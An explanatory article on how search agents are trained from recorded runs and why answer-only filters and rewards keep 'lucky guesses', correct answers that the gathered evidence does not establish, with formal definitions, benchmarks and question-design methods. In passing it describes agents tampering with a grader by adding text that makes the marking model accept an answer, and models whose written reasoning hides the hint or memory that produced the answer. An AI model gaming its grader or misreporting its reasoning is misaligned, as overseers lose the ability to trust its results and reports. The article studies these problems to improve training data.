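# Lucky guesses in agent training data: checking every condition of a question, and what answer-only filters miss

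## How search agents are trained on recorded runs

A search agent is a language model with tools for looking things up, usually a search engine and a program that opens web pages. Given a question, it searches, reads the results, searches again and eventually writes an answer. Companies sell such agents under names like "deep research", and academic groups train open versions. Much of the training relies on recorded runs. Developers collect runs of agents answering questions, keep the ones that ended in the right answer, and train a new model to produce similar text.

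A run can end in the right answer even though the agent checked only some of the question's conditions. A model trained on many such runs may learn to stop early and guess. How likely this is depends on the kind of question developers use and on what the training rewards.

### The agent loop

Most search agents follow a pattern from *ReAct* (2022), in which a language model alternates between writing out its reasoning and calling a tool. A tool call is a line of structured text that names a tool and gives it an input. The surrounding software runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model reads next. This repeats until the model writes a final answer instead of a tool call.

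The agents' tools are simple. *WebDancer* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) gave its agent a search tool that returns ten titles with snippets, and a visit tool that returns evidence and a summary from one page. *OpenResearcher* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used three tools, one to search, one to open a page, and one to find an exact string in the open page.

A trajectory is the full record of one run. As Li and colleagues define it, the record starts with the question, the standing instructions and a description of the tools. Each round then adds a piece of reasoning $r$, an action $a$ and an observation $o$, which is what the tool returned. The last round has no observation because its action is the answer. The model therefore chooses to stop as it chooses any other action, based on everything already in the record.

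Trajectories vary widely in length. One question was which writer Merriam-Webster quoted for its word of the day on June 27, 2022. The agent that Li and colleagues trained found the entry for "jingoism", saw a quotation from Annie Levin, rechecked the page, and answered after five tool calls. The runs they collected for training averaged 52.8 calls, and the longest had 185.

### Questions written backwards from the answer

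The dictionary question is easy because it names the page that answers it, which harder questions don't do. The best-known collection of harder questions is BrowseComp, a benchmark of 1,266 questions that Jason Wei and colleagues released in 2025. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (Allabadi, Bradbury and Malof, 2025), BrowseComp's question writers picked a person, place or thing, chose properties that together single it out, and asked for whatever has all of them. One question asks for a short-lived 1990s television series with an actor born in Tennessee, an actor who immigrated from the Caribbean, and an actor whose father spent more than three decades in law enforcement.

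Each such requirement is a condition, which many papers call a constraint or a clue. No search engine indexes television series by the jobs of the actors' fathers, so the answer is hard to find, but someone who already has a candidate series can look up its cast fairly quickly. The writers also made sure that another person could not solve the question within ten minutes and that the models of the time failed on it.

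Even careful people find it hard to write conditions that only one answer meets. Zhou, Leon and colleagues (2025) built *BrowseComp-ZH*, a Chinese counterpart, the same way, using annotators who all held at least a master's degree. They ran several strong agents on 404 finished questions and checked the agents' answers for alternatives that also met every condition. They discarded 115 of the questions because the answers were ambiguous.

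Not all hard search questions have this shape. *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a Korean benchmark, separates "parallel-branching" questions, where independent conditions intersect on one answer, from "multi-hop" questions, where the agent needs one finding before it can look for the next. Its verified set has 140 parallel-branching questions and 160 multi-hop questions. The parallel-branching questions matter more here because an agent can leave out a condition and still have a candidate answer.

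Here is an invented question of the parallel kind: "Which composer was born in a port town, first studied law, taught at a conservatory in the 1920s, wrote an opera on a folk tale, and died in an Olympic year?" The question writer's reference answer, called the gold answer, is "Composer A".

Marking an answer to this question takes seconds because it only involves comparing two names, but checking that the answer meets every condition takes far longer. In *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) did this slower check on BrowseComp questions to build a fixed document collection for the benchmark. Their annotators had to mark the passage that justified each clue, and where a question asked for a person with five characteristics, the documents had to support all five. Fourteen students spent more than 400 hours on this, and 830 of the 1,005 questions they examined passed. To score accuracy,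 however, the researchers use a language model to compare an agent's final answer with the gold answer, as in the original benchmark.

### From questions to training data

Benchmarks of this size are too small to train on, so developers synthesise questions. Wu and colleagues made about 60,000 by crawling informative websites and having GPT-4o write questions from the pages. They made another 40,000 by starting from a simple question and repeatedly replacing something it names with a description found through search. Each replacement adds to the steps needed to reach the answer without changing it.

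Pang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Glasseek*, write the BrowseComp idea down as a formula. They start from an obscure target $t$ and look for core clues, each of which leaves a set of candidates $\mathcal{C}_i$, such that

$$|\mathcal{C}_i| \geq \tau \ \text{ for every clue } i, \qquad \bigcap_i \mathcal{C}_i = \{t\}.$$

Each clue alone must match at least $\tau$ candidates, and all the clues together must match only the target. In the composer example, many composers came from port towns and many gave up law, but only one meets all five conditions. A checking model then searches for another entity that fits the finished question, and if it finds one, the question goes back for repair. A second check has a strong model solve the question from scratch.

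A capable model, called the teacher, then attempts every question several times. Wu and colleagues allowed up to five attempts, using GPT-4o for trajectories with short reasoning and the reasoning model QwQ-Plus for those with long reasoning. Li and colleagues took roughly 6,000 questions from the MiroVerse dataset and had the open model GPT-OSS-120B attempt each one 16 times, searching an offline collection of 15 million documents. The teacher never saw the gold answer and was told to stop only when confident.

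Repeated attempts help because the teacher is inconsistent. A single attempt succeeded 56.7% of the time, while 79.2% of the questions had at least one success in sixteen attempts.

Suppose the teacher's attempts at the composer question include a full run and a short run. In the full run, the agent searches for composers who abandoned law and opens a biography of Composer A. It then looks up the conservatory's staff history, a catalogue of operas and an obituary, and checks the year of death against a list of Olympic Games. In the short run, the agent searches for conservatory teachers who wrote folk-tale operas, finds an encyclopedia entry for Composer A that covers both points, writes that this must be the person, and answers.

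| Condition | Full run | Short run |
|---|---|---|
| Born in a port town | Evidence in the biography | No evidence |
| First studied law | Evidence in the biography | No evidence |
| Taught at a conservatory in the 1920s | Evidence in the staff history | Evidence in the encyclopedia entry |
| Wrote an opera on a folk tale | Evidence in the opera catalogue | Evidence in the encyclopedia entry |
| Died in an Olympic year | Evidence in the obituary and the list of Games | No evidence |
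| Final answer | Composer A | Composer A |

The evidence in the short run doesn't rule out another composer who taught in the 1920s and wrote a folk-tale opera. The run's answer is therefore a lucky guess, meaning a correct answer that the evidence doesn't establish.

Developers then filter the attempts. Running a model repeatedly and keeping only the runs that pass some test is called rejection sampling, and the most common test is whether the final answer matches the gold answer. A filter that checks only the final answer is called an outcome-only filter, and it keeps both composer runs. Li and colleagues first removed runs that were too long, malformed or inconclusive, which left more than 97,000. They then kept only the runs with correct answers, about 55,000.

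Other filters are somewhat stricter or looser. *ProMSA* (2026), which trains an agent to answer questions about images, requires a correct final answer and well-formed tool calls that run. *UNIBROWSE* (2026) uses about 8,000 trajectories that passed only basic quality checks for the first training stage of another multimodal agent. The filter in *WebDancer* is stricter than either. Wu and colleagues discarded malformed runs and wrong answers, applied rules against hallucination and heavy repetition, and then had a language model assess whether each run avoided redundant information, stayed on its goal, and reasoned logically and accurately. About 14,000 trajectories remained. A judge with those instructions might well object to the short composer run, but none of the criteria explicitly requires evidence for every condition.

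### Learning by imitation

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a new model, the student, to reproduce the trajectories that survived. A language model works by giving a probability to every possible next token, a word or piece of a word. SFT goes through a recorded run, looks at the probability the student gave to what the teacher actually wrote, and adjusts the student so that this probability rises. The quantity it minimises, in the version Wu and colleagues use, is

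$$L = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i:\, x_i \neq o} \log \pi_\theta(x_i \mid tc, x_{<i}).$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the student, $tc$ is the task description, $x_{<i}$ is everything earlier in the run, and $N$ is the number of parts the teacher wrote. The condition $x_i \neq o$ leaves out the tool results, which the student reads but does not learn to write, because the search engine supplies them in a real run.

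Minimizing the loss trains the student to copy every reasoning step and action, including the final answer. The full composer run is an example of answering once there is evidence for five conditions, and the short run is an example of answering after two. The loss weights tokens from both runs equally.

Li and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model only to imitate recorded runs, which took about eight hours on eight processors. Its accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus rose from 20.8% to 54.8%.

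### Learning from reward

Many developers go on to reinforcement learning. The student now attempts questions itself, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. An outcome reward is a score that depends only on the final answer. Wu and colleagues come close to that with

$$R = 0.1 \times \text{format} + 0.9 \times \text{answer},$$

where both parts are either 0 or 1. The format part checks that the output and tool calls follow the required syntax. For the answer part, a language model judges whether the response is correct.

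On GAIA, a benchmark of practical tasks for AI assistants, a model trained with reinforcement learning but no imitation stage solved only 5% of the tasks within three attempts, probably because a model that cannot yet use the tools almost never earns a reward to learn from. The best model trained with both stages reached 64.1%.

The usual algorithm is group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning. An older method, proximal policy optimisation, needs a second model of similar size to estimate how well an attempt ought to do. GRPO replaces that estimate with the average of a group. The student attempts the same question $G$ times, and attempt $i$, with reward $r_i$, gets the advantage

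$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

Suppose the student attempts the composer question 16 times and gives the right answer, "Composer A", four times. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct run gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong run about −0.58, and every token in a run gets that run's advantage. The update makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, within a limit on how much one update can change their probabilities.

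If all 16 attempts at a question are right, or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the student learns nothing from them. Developers therefore favour questions that the student answers correctly only some of the time. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) selects about 2,000 such questions before training. Wu and colleagues use a GRPO variant called DAPO, which drops questions with all-right or all-wrong attempts during training.

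Training methods have kept changing, and scores have risen sharply. In 2025 the agent from *WebDancer* answered 3.8% of BrowseComp questions on a single try. In October 2026 Pang and colleagues reported 61.6% for a model with 9 billion parameters. Their runs can involve hundreds of tool calls, too many to fit in the model's context at once, so the system summarises the history at intervals, and training splits the run at those points. All the pieces share the single reward given at the end of the run.

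If the reward depends only on the answer, the full and the short composer run would therefore earn the same advantage at every step, including the one where each stops searching. Developers could also score the individual steps. *DeepSeekMath* describes a version of GRPO in which a separate model rates each step of a mathematical solution. For search questions, data that could be used for this sometimes already exists. *UNIBROWSE* records the key evidence steps of every question while building it. It uses these steps to select and analyse questions, but its reward depends only on the answer and the format.

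## What counts as a lucky guess

The short composer run is an easy case because it has evidence for only two of the five conditions. Some developers already filter out lucky guesses. *OmniVL-Guard Pro* (2026) trains a forensic agent for images and text, and uses a language model to check that each run contains sufficient evidence "rather than arriving at the correct answer through lucky guessing". Deciding how much evidence is sufficient is harder, and researchers have set different standards.

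### Correct, reached and supported answers

The most exact definitions come from work on knowledge graphs. A knowledge graph is a database that stores each fact as a triple, such as (Composer A, taught at, the conservatory). An agent queries the graph instead of searching web pages. Because every fact has a fixed form, a program can check exactly which ones the agent retrieved.

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Clearing the FoG*, grade answers at three levels. Let $y^*$ be the gold answer and $\hat{y}$ the agent's answer. Let $\mathcal{T}(\tau)$ be the triples that the run $\tau$ retrieved, and $\mathcal{E}(\tau)$ all the people, places and things named in its results. The question becomes a formal query $\ell$, a list of patterns that must all hold at once. The answer is then

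- **correct** if $\hat{y}$ matches $y^*$,
- **reached** if $y^* \in \mathcal{E}(\tau)$,
- **supported** if $y^* \in \text{SPARQL}(\ell, \mathcal{T}(\tau))$.

SPARQL is a language for querying such graphs. To test for support, one runs the question as a SPARQL query on only the triples the agent retrieved and checks whether it returns the gold answer. It does so only if every pattern in the query has a match. In the short composer run, the patterns for the port town, the law degree and the Olympic year have no match, so the query returns nothing. Composer A is correct in that run, and it is reached because the encyclopedia entry names A, but it is not supported.

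An agent can give a correct answer without having found it. For one agent that Sun and colleagues tested, at least 9% of the correct answers never appeared in any result. Even when the answer does appear, the results may not show that it meets every condition of the question. In one of the paper's examples, the question is who was prime minister of Pakistan in 1999. A triple linking a politician to the office contains the right name, but doesn't establish that this person held the office in 1999.

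Different sets of facts can support the same answer. Each training question comes with a list of triples that together suffice for the answer, and the share of the list that a run retrieves is its evidence coverage. Full coverage guarantees that the answer is supported, but an answer can also be supported with partial coverage if the agent established it from other triples. A triple that the model remembers but never retrieves doesn't count as evidence.

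### Underverified answers

Web pages don't come as triples, so someone has to judge what they establish. Ko, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Enough Not Enough?*, split each question into conditions $C_1, \dots, C_n$ and have a language model keep a ledger as it reads through the run. For each candidate answer $k$ and each condition, the ledger has two entries:

$$E(k, C_i) \in \{\text{satisfied}, \text{refuted}, \text{unknown}\}, \qquad B(k, C_i) \in \{\text{affirm}, \text{deny}, \text{unaddressed}\}.$$

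$E$ is what the search results establish, and $B$ is what the agent appears to believe. A final answer $a$ is underverified if the agent has committed to it and

$$\exists\, C_i : E(a, C_i) \neq \text{satisfied}.$$

One gap is enough. The gold answer plays no part in the formula, so a correct answer can be underverified.

Comparing the two entries gives a rough diagnosis. Ko and colleagues call it a bare assertion when the agent affirms a condition for which the evidence is unknown, and a premature exit when the agent stops without addressing an unknown condition, as in the short composer run. An agent can also overlook a refutation, or repeat searches that add nothing and then give up.

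The ledger can also reveal faults in the gold answers. Ko and colleagues reviewed 37 answers from one agent that had evidence for every condition but didn't match the gold answer. They concluded that 24 were right and that the gold answers were incomplete. In this field, "correct" means matching the gold answer, which is usually but not always right.

### Identifying subsets and open rivals

Both of those definitions require evidence for every condition. Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FORT-Searcher*, ask for less. For any group $\mathcal{P}$ of a question's conditions, they write

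$$\text{Ans}(\mathcal{P}) = \{x : c(x) = 1 \text{ for all } c \in \mathcal{P}\}$$

for the set of candidates that meet all of them. The group is an identifying subset if $\text{Ans}(\mathcal{P}) = \{y^*\}$, that is, if only the gold answer meets it. Suppose A is the only composer who was born in a port town, first studied law and taught at a conservatory in the 1920s. Those conditions then form an identifying subset, and the opera and the year of death do nothing more to single A out.

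Deng and colleagues use the idea to work out the least searching that a question could require. They imagine a solver that follows what they call a no-guessing rule, under which it may answer only after its retrieved evidence verifies an identifying subset. The rule is hard to apply to a real solver because one has to know everybody who meets the conditions in $\mathcal{P}$, and Deng and colleagues accept that nobody can work that out exactly on the open web. The rule also doesn't require the solver to know that its subset is identifying.

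*Why Didn't It Check?* (Bronder, 2026) reports a small experiment on what the agent was in a position to know. The model sees a table of five candidates and must name one only if no other candidate qualifies. The table leaves out one fact about a rival, which the model could get with a single tool call. A program tries every possible value of the missing fact and works out the right answer for each. If the right answer changes, a model that names a candidate without making the call has made an unsupported claim.

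Each task has two hidden versions that look identical to the model. The claim is right in the version where the missing fact rules the rival out, and wrong in the version where the rival also qualifies. In one experiment, the model made 21 unsupported claims, of which 11 were right. Those 11 were lucky guesses, because nothing the model had seen distinguished the two versions.

Ko and colleagues' ledger could not reveal a problem with some of these claims, because the chosen candidate met every condition and the gap concerned another candidate. The difference disappears when a question has exactly one answer, because proving that A meets every condition then rules out everyone else. Question writers promise a single answer but can't always ensure one, as the ambiguous questions in BrowseComp-ZH showed.

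### Other routes to a right answer

A model may remember the answer from its training. In *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), one model without tools answered 44.5% of BrowseComp questions correctly within four attempts. Remembering differs from guessing because the model has a reason for its answer, even though the run doesn't show it. The distinction isn't sharp, because a memory can be weak. When the same model could search a collection stripped of all supporting documents, it answered only 8.0% correctly, so many of its memories were probably weak enough that it abandoned them after a fruitless search.

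Changing the evidence is one way to tell these routes apart. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, gave agents biology questions with data files, then repeated the runs with the relevant evidence deleted or reversed. An agent that derives its answer from the data responds to both changes. An agent that remembers the answer keeps it in both cases. An agent that works by elimination keeps its answer after a deletion, because the evidence against the other options is still there, but changes it after a reversal. In one run where the expected answer was a gene that had been deleted from the data, the agent noticed that the gene was missing and chose it anyway as "the only option left". Claude agents were right 95% of the time with the data and 83% without it, but they were both right and responsive to both changes only 41% of the time.

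Errors can also cancel out. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026) cites earlier work on reasoning about images that found high accuracy alongside logically broken steps. In the composer example, an agent might misread the question as asking about the 1910s, then misread the staff history so that A's years there, 1922 to 1929, seem to fit. The page it retrieved still supports A, so if the other conditions also have evidence, the answer is supported even though the agent made two errors in its reasoning.

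Tampering with the grader is different from a lucky guess. An agent might, for example, add text to its answer that causes the marking model to accept it. With a lucky guess, the grader works correctly because the two names match.

A short run is also not necessarily a lucky one. If one good encyclopedia entry covers all five conditions, a search and a page visit are enough. *SearchArt* (2026) selects successful runs that are concise and well supported, on the view that redundant searches make poor training examples.

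### Hard cases

The definitions give the same result for the two composer runs but different results for the runs below, all of which end with "Composer A". The last column applies Bronder's test to the composer question.

| What the agent does | Supported | Underverified | Identifying subset verified | Missing evidence could change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names A from memory, then finds evidence for all five conditions | Yes | No | Yes | No |
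| Finds evidence for three conditions that identify A, without knowing that they do | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Finds evidence for the same three and shows that no rival meets them | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Writes "all conditions are met" without evidence for any | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Takes all five from one unreliable page | Yes | No | Yes | No |

This run isn't lucky under any of the definitions, because although the agent started with a guess or a memory, it had the evidence by the time it answered. Deng and colleagues would still flag it, because they want to know whether an agent has to search to answer a question. Their imaginary solver can only look up names that appear in the question or an earlier result. For real runs, they record whether the model names the gold answer before it appears in any result.

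Zhang and Li would ask whether the agent would have dropped A if the pages had contradicted it. They prove that no single run can answer this question, because for any recorded run, two agents could produce it word for word and still respond differently when the evidence changes. This difference matters for judging an agent, but less for choosing training examples, because a student learning by imitation gets the same text from either agent.

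**Three conditions that happen to suffice.** The disagreement is sharpest in this case. The run satisfies the no-guessing rule because only A meets the three conditions, but the agent doesn't know that. From what it has seen, another composer might meet all five while A fails the last two. The agent would have stopped even if a dozen people had met the three conditions, so the run is a lucky guess in the ordinary sense.

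Suppose the agent finds a complete list of the conservatory's teachers in the 1920s, checks each one, and finds that only A was born in a port town and first studied law. If the question has an answer, it must be A. The answer is underverified, because the agent has no evidence for two other conditions, but it isn't lucky. A judge therefore needs to record separately whether an answer is underverified and whether it is a guess. The judging instructions in *SearchAtlas* (2026) have one field for whether the evidence supports the final answer and another for whether the agent checked all the conditions. This distinction doesn't settle whether training should accept such a run.

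All four tests reject the run in which the agent merely claims that "all conditions are met". The claim changes the agent's recorded belief from "unaddressed" to "affirm", which turns a premature exit into a bare assertion, but it adds no evidence. A careless judge could still accept it. *UI-Mate* (2026), which trains agents to operate graphical interfaces, tracks the evidence for each part of a task throughout the run, partly so that an agent's own narration can't hide a partial failure.

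A run that relies on one unreliable page passes every test, because every test assumes that the retrieved text is accurate. Sun and colleagues treat the graph as the reference and acknowledge that real graphs can be incomplete, outdated or noisy. Of the 37 answers that Ko and colleagues reviewed, 5 were wrong because they relied on unreliable or outdated information. If the page happens to be right about A, the agent was lucky in its source, but none of these definitions covers that kind of luck. A single page is enough if it is reliable, such as an authoritative biography.

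### Why tool results are firmer evidence than reasoning

All of these tests depend on knowing what evidence the agent had. The tool results are the best guide to that because the model doesn't write them, whereas it can write anything in its reasoning. If no result in the record mentions a port town, the agent didn't find out about it during that run. Ko and colleagues therefore have their judging model fill in the evidence entries only from search results, quoting a snippet verbatim for each, and the belief entries only from the agent's reasoning.

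The reasoning may also leave out what produced the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes two routes from a prompt to an answer, one through the written reasoning and one that bypasses it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers put a hint about the answer into the prompt, and models often followed the hint without mentioning it. Other work found that models kept writing out reasoning long after they had settled on an answer. *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) raises the same concern about agents, whose stated reasons for using a tool may be justifications after the fact. A model that recognised Composer A straight from the question could still write as if its search had led it to the answer.

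The reasoning text is still useful. It tends to be more faithful when the model needs it to do the task, and it can show when a name first came up. Deng and colleagues had annotators check 100 runs in which the model seemed to name the answer before it appeared in any result, and the annotators confirmed 89.

Tool results show what evidence the agent saw, but not whether it used that evidence. In *LiveBrowseComp*, after a search returned evidence for the answer, that evidence appeared in the model's reasoning or answer within the next three rounds less than a third of the time. Search queries help fill this gap by showing what the agent was trying to find out. *LiveBrowseComp* also traced where the key information in each query first appeared, and found that for every model tested, more than half of the queries started from something the model had come up with itself.

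## How a question can be answered from part of its clues

An agent that checks only some of a question's conditions is more likely to be right if those conditions are enough to identify the answer. Researchers first found this problem in reading tests, years before anyone trained search agents.

### Reading questions that needed only one passage

HotpotQA, released in 2018, is a collection of questions that people wrote to require facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs. In the usual setup, a model receives those two paragraphs mixed with eight others, called distractors. In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) trained a model that reads each paragraph separately, so it could not combine facts from two. It scored 67 on F1, a measure of word overlap with the reference answer where 100 is a perfect match. The best systems at the time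 scored just under 70. Graduate students also did nearly as well without one of the two necessary paragraphs, scoring 82 on 200 of the questions, compared with 87 when they had all ten paragraphs.

One question asks for the former name of the animal that a certain Congolese reserve protects. The reader is meant to learn that the reserve protects bonobos and then look up their former name. But only one of the ten paragraphs describes an animal, and its first line gives that name, pygmy chimpanzee.

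Min and colleagues sorted 100 questions by hand and found that only 27 needed both steps. In 35, as in the bonobo question, the distractors were too weak. Another 26 could be answered from part of the question, whatever the distractors were. One of these asks which industrialist, known as the father of modern American shipbuilding, founded Kaiser Ventures. The company had one founder, so a reader can ignore the other details. Redundant conditions matter as much for a search agent as in a reading test, though weak distractors matter less because the web describes a great many animals.

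Chen and Durrett (2019), in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, found much the same with a model that scores each sentence separately. It picked a sentence containing the answer for 57% of HotpotQA questions, against 5% for random choice. Often the question's wording was enough to identify the sentence. For example, a question about the Oberoi family asks where their hotel company has its head office, and one sentence describes a hotel company with its head office in Delhi. The 57% probably somewhat overstates how many questions a one-step reader could answer, since a sentence can contain several plausible answers.

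*Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?* (2020) named this behaviour disconnected reasoning. A model reasons this way if it doesn't use one supporting fact to select and use the other. In *MuSiQue* (2021), the same researchers, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, tried to build questions that prevent it. They start by supposing that a model gets each step of a question right with probability $p$, and can answer the last step without the earlier ones with probability $r$. Working through all $k$ steps succeeds with probability at most $p^k$, which shrinks as questions get longer, while $r$ stays the same. With $p = 0.9$ and four steps, working through every step succeeds about 66% of the time, so a model that can answer the last step alone 70% of the time does better by skipping the rest.

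They therefore built questions from the bottom up, by chaining simple questions so that the answer to one appears in the wording of the next. Let $q_i$ be a step that mentions $a_j$, the answer to the earlier step $q_j$, and let $q_i^{m_j}$ be the same step with that answer blanked out. A chain requires connected reasoning if

$$M(q_i^{m_j}) \neq a_i \quad \text{for every link } (q_j, q_i),$$

where $M$ is a strong model trained on such blanked questions. If $M$ can still find the answer $a_i$, the earlier step wasn't necessary. One HotpotQA question that fails this test asks about the satirical novel that made the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect* famous. A model doesn't need to know that the author is Kurt Vonnegut, because the paragraphs mention only one person best known for a satirical novel.

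The filter kept only 26.5% of the candidate second steps. A model that reads a single paragraph scored 64.8 on HotpotQA but 32.0 on the finished MuSiQue questions, and its score rose to 59.2 when Trivedi and colleagues left the filter out. The guarantee depends on the model used as $M$, so a stronger model might still answer some of the questions without following every step. Researchers still use the collection, and *ConRAG* (2026) describes one of its chains, which goes from the place where Billy Giles died to the currency used there.

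MuSiQue's method relies on a fixed order of steps and a fixed set of paragraphs, and a BrowseComp-style question has neither. The agent can start from any clue, and it searches the open web, so nobody can choose the distractors.

### The cheapest route to an answer

Deng and colleagues developed a theory for this second kind of question. It gives a lower limit on how much searching their imaginary solver must do if it has no prior knowledge of the subject and answers only after verifying an identifying subset, a group of conditions that only the gold answer meets:

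$$D_{\text{post}}(q) \;\geq\; Q_\Sigma^{\star} = \min_{\mathcal{P} \in \mathcal{I}_q} Q_\Sigma(\mathcal{P}) \;\geq\; \min_{\mathcal{P} \in \mathcal{I}_q} \max\{M_{\text{ev}}(\mathcal{P}),\, \text{dep}(\mathcal{P})\}.$$

The symbols mean the following:

- $D_{\text{post}}(q)$ is the lowest average number of search calls that any such solver needs for question $q$, counting only its successful attempts.
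- $\mathcal{I}_q$ is the collection of all identifying subsets of the question's conditions, and $\mathcal{P}$ is one of them.
- $\Sigma$ is the search tool, and $Q_\Sigma(\mathcal{P})$ is the smallest number of calls that can verify $\mathcal{P}$ with it.
- $M_{\text{ev}}(\mathcal{P})$ is the smallest number of calls that would bring in the evidence for $\mathcal{P}$ if the solver could run any query from the start.
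- $\text{dep}(\mathcal{P})$ is the number of queries that have to come one after another, because each needs a name or number from the result before it.

A successful run has verified some identifying subset by the end, so it needs at least as many calls as the verification that uses the fewest. That verification has to collect all the evidence for its subset, which takes at least $M_{\text{ev}}$ calls, and it includes its own longest chain of dependent queries, which takes at least $\text{dep}$ calls.

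Suppose again that Composer A is the only composer who was born in a port town, first studied law and taught at a conservatory in the 1920s. A biography covers the birth and the law degree and names the conservatory. The conservatory's staff history gives the dates. If each page takes one call, then $M_{\text{ev}} = 2$. The solver can't look up the staff history until it has found the conservatory's name in the biography, so $\text{dep} = 2$. The question has five conditions, but two calls are enough to answer it because the solver doesn't need to check the opera or the year of death.

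The minimum in the formula is taken over every identifying subset, including ones the question writer never noticed. If the composer question gave the opera's title, a single search for it could bring up a page naming A as the composer. That one condition would then be an identifying subset, and $Q_\Sigma^{\star}$ would be 1 even if the question had fifty other clues arranged in an elaborate graph.

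Adding clues to a question that already has a unique answer therefore can't raise $Q_\Sigma^{\star}$. Every subset of clues that identified the answer before still does, and the new clue may create one that takes less searching. To raise $Q_\Sigma^{\star}$, a writer has to weaken the existing clues or make them harder to search for.

A low value is weaker evidence than a high one, because it shows only that a short route exists, and an agent may search for a long time before it finds the right query. A high value means that every successful run must be long, but only if the solver follows the rules. A real agent can avoid this limit by guessing or remembering the answer.

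### Four ways the route becomes short

Deng and colleagues identify four risks and illustrate each with a run on a question from existing open training data.

Several clues can be on the same page. One question describes a Pacific holding company that grew out of ventures a hospitality businessman started in Apia, the capital of Samoa, in the early twentieth century. The agent's first query combined these details, and a single search snippet named Grey Investment Group, described it as a Samoan investment enterprise specialising in tourism and hospitality, and mentioned its assets across the Pacific. That one result supplied most of the several pieces of evidence the question seems to require, which lowers $M_{\text{ev}}$ in the formula.

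A single clue can be specific enough to give away the answer, as in the Kaiser Ventures example, and this also happens on the open web. Another question asks for the year in which a refugee convention opened for signature, an American network began regular colour broadcasts in late June, and a grappling match took place in a country on the Paraná River. The fourth clue is that the UN agency administering the convention shares much of its mandate with a larger intergovernmental body. The agent searched only for the colour broadcasts, found 1951, and made it the main candidate before checking any other clue. When one clue is this specific, $\mathcal{I}_q$ contains very small groups of conditions.

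The question can contain something to search for directly. A long question about a forestry union leader in British Columbia quotes him as saying that people in the province "want to work, not protest". The agent used these words almost unchanged in its second query, and the results named Jack Munro. The query also included the union and the city, which the agent had already identified, but Deng and colleagues attribute the result to the distinctive quotation. Exposed names, numbers and phrases like this lower $\text{dep}$, because the agent can immediately run queries that should have come late. A distinctive quotation is also a very specific clue, so the categories overlap.

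The agent can sometimes answer from prior knowledge. One question starts with a telegraph-era machine in a coastal town, moves on to a Roman conqueror who crossed a boundary river, and ends by asking which legendary queen died after a naval battle. The agent named Cleopatra before searching. Prior knowledge doesn't change $Q_\Sigma^{\star}$, which assumes a solver without it, but it makes the question easy for any model trained on some Roman history.

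In all four cases the agent could have stopped almost at once and been marked right, but stopping would have been easier to justify in some cases than in others. The Munro result may well have established who made the statement, whereas naming Cleopatra from memory did not confirm anything about the town or its machine.

### Measuring exposure in real runs

Nobody can compute $Q_\Sigma^{\star}$ exactly on the open web, so Deng and colleagues instead run an agent on the questions and measure three things in its successful runs:

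- The solving cost $\Omega(\tau)$ is the number of search calls in the run $\tau$.
- The answer hit time $T_{\text{hit}}(\tau)$ is the round in which the gold answer first appears, either in a search result or in the model's own text. Anything before the first search counts as round 0.
- The answer-before-evidence indicator $I_{\text{prior}}(\tau)$ is 1 if the model names the gold answer before any result contains it, and 0 otherwise.

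A run can take many calls even when the answer appears almost immediately. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the agent, questions from OpenSeeker, an open training set, took 50.2 calls on average, but the answer first appeared at round 2.5. In 20.0% of the successful runs, the model named the answer before it appeared in any evidence.

Deng and colleagues compared six open training sets (InfoSeek, MiroVerse-Voyager, DeepDive, DeepResearch-9K, OpenSeeker and REDSearcher) with questions from their own method, FORT. They ran a different agent on 200 questions from each, with the same search budget.

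| Training set | Round of first exposure | Search calls | Answer named before evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepResearch-9K | 3.4 | 47.8 | 27.2% |
| InfoSeek | 5.7 | 20.6 | 2.0% |
| MiroVerse-Voyager | 5.9 | 30.6 | 5.7% |
| OpenSeeker | 9.3 | 84.7 | 31.9% |
| DeepDive | 15.5 | 47.7 | 7.4% |
| REDSearcher | 18.7 | 92.1 | 11.8% |
| FORT | 46.9 | 141.0 | 11.0% |

DeepDive and DeepResearch-9K took almost the same number of calls, but the answer appeared at round 15.5 in one and round 3.4 in the other. Anyone choosing training questions by run length would have treated the two sets as equally hard.

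The numbers depend on the agent as well as the question. OpenSeeker's questions took an average of 50.2 calls with one agent and 84.7 with the other, and the first exposure moved from round 2.5 to round 9.3. The averages also leave out failed runs, so for a hard set they describe only the questions the agent solved. A round can include several calls, so the first two columns aren't on quite the same scale.

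A more basic problem with treating an early exposure as a fault is that a careful run and an aimless one can have the same hit time, which measures only how long the answer took to find. In the full composer run, the name Composer A appears as soon as the agent opens the biography, and the agent spends the rest of the run checking the remaining conditions. That run has many calls and an early hit time, like the OpenSeeker average. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the calls after the first exposure may be verification, detours or both.

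### Writing questions without short routes

FORT builds each question from a graph of facts about real people, places and things, using steps meant to block the four risks.

It starts from an obscure entity in Wikidata, a public database of facts, preferably one without an English Wikipedia page, so that the model is less likely to know the answer. A quick search first removes entities that have too little information on the web. Where possible, the graph begins as a closed loop of relations instead of a simple chain, so that the question can describe entities through their relations to each other without naming the ones in between.

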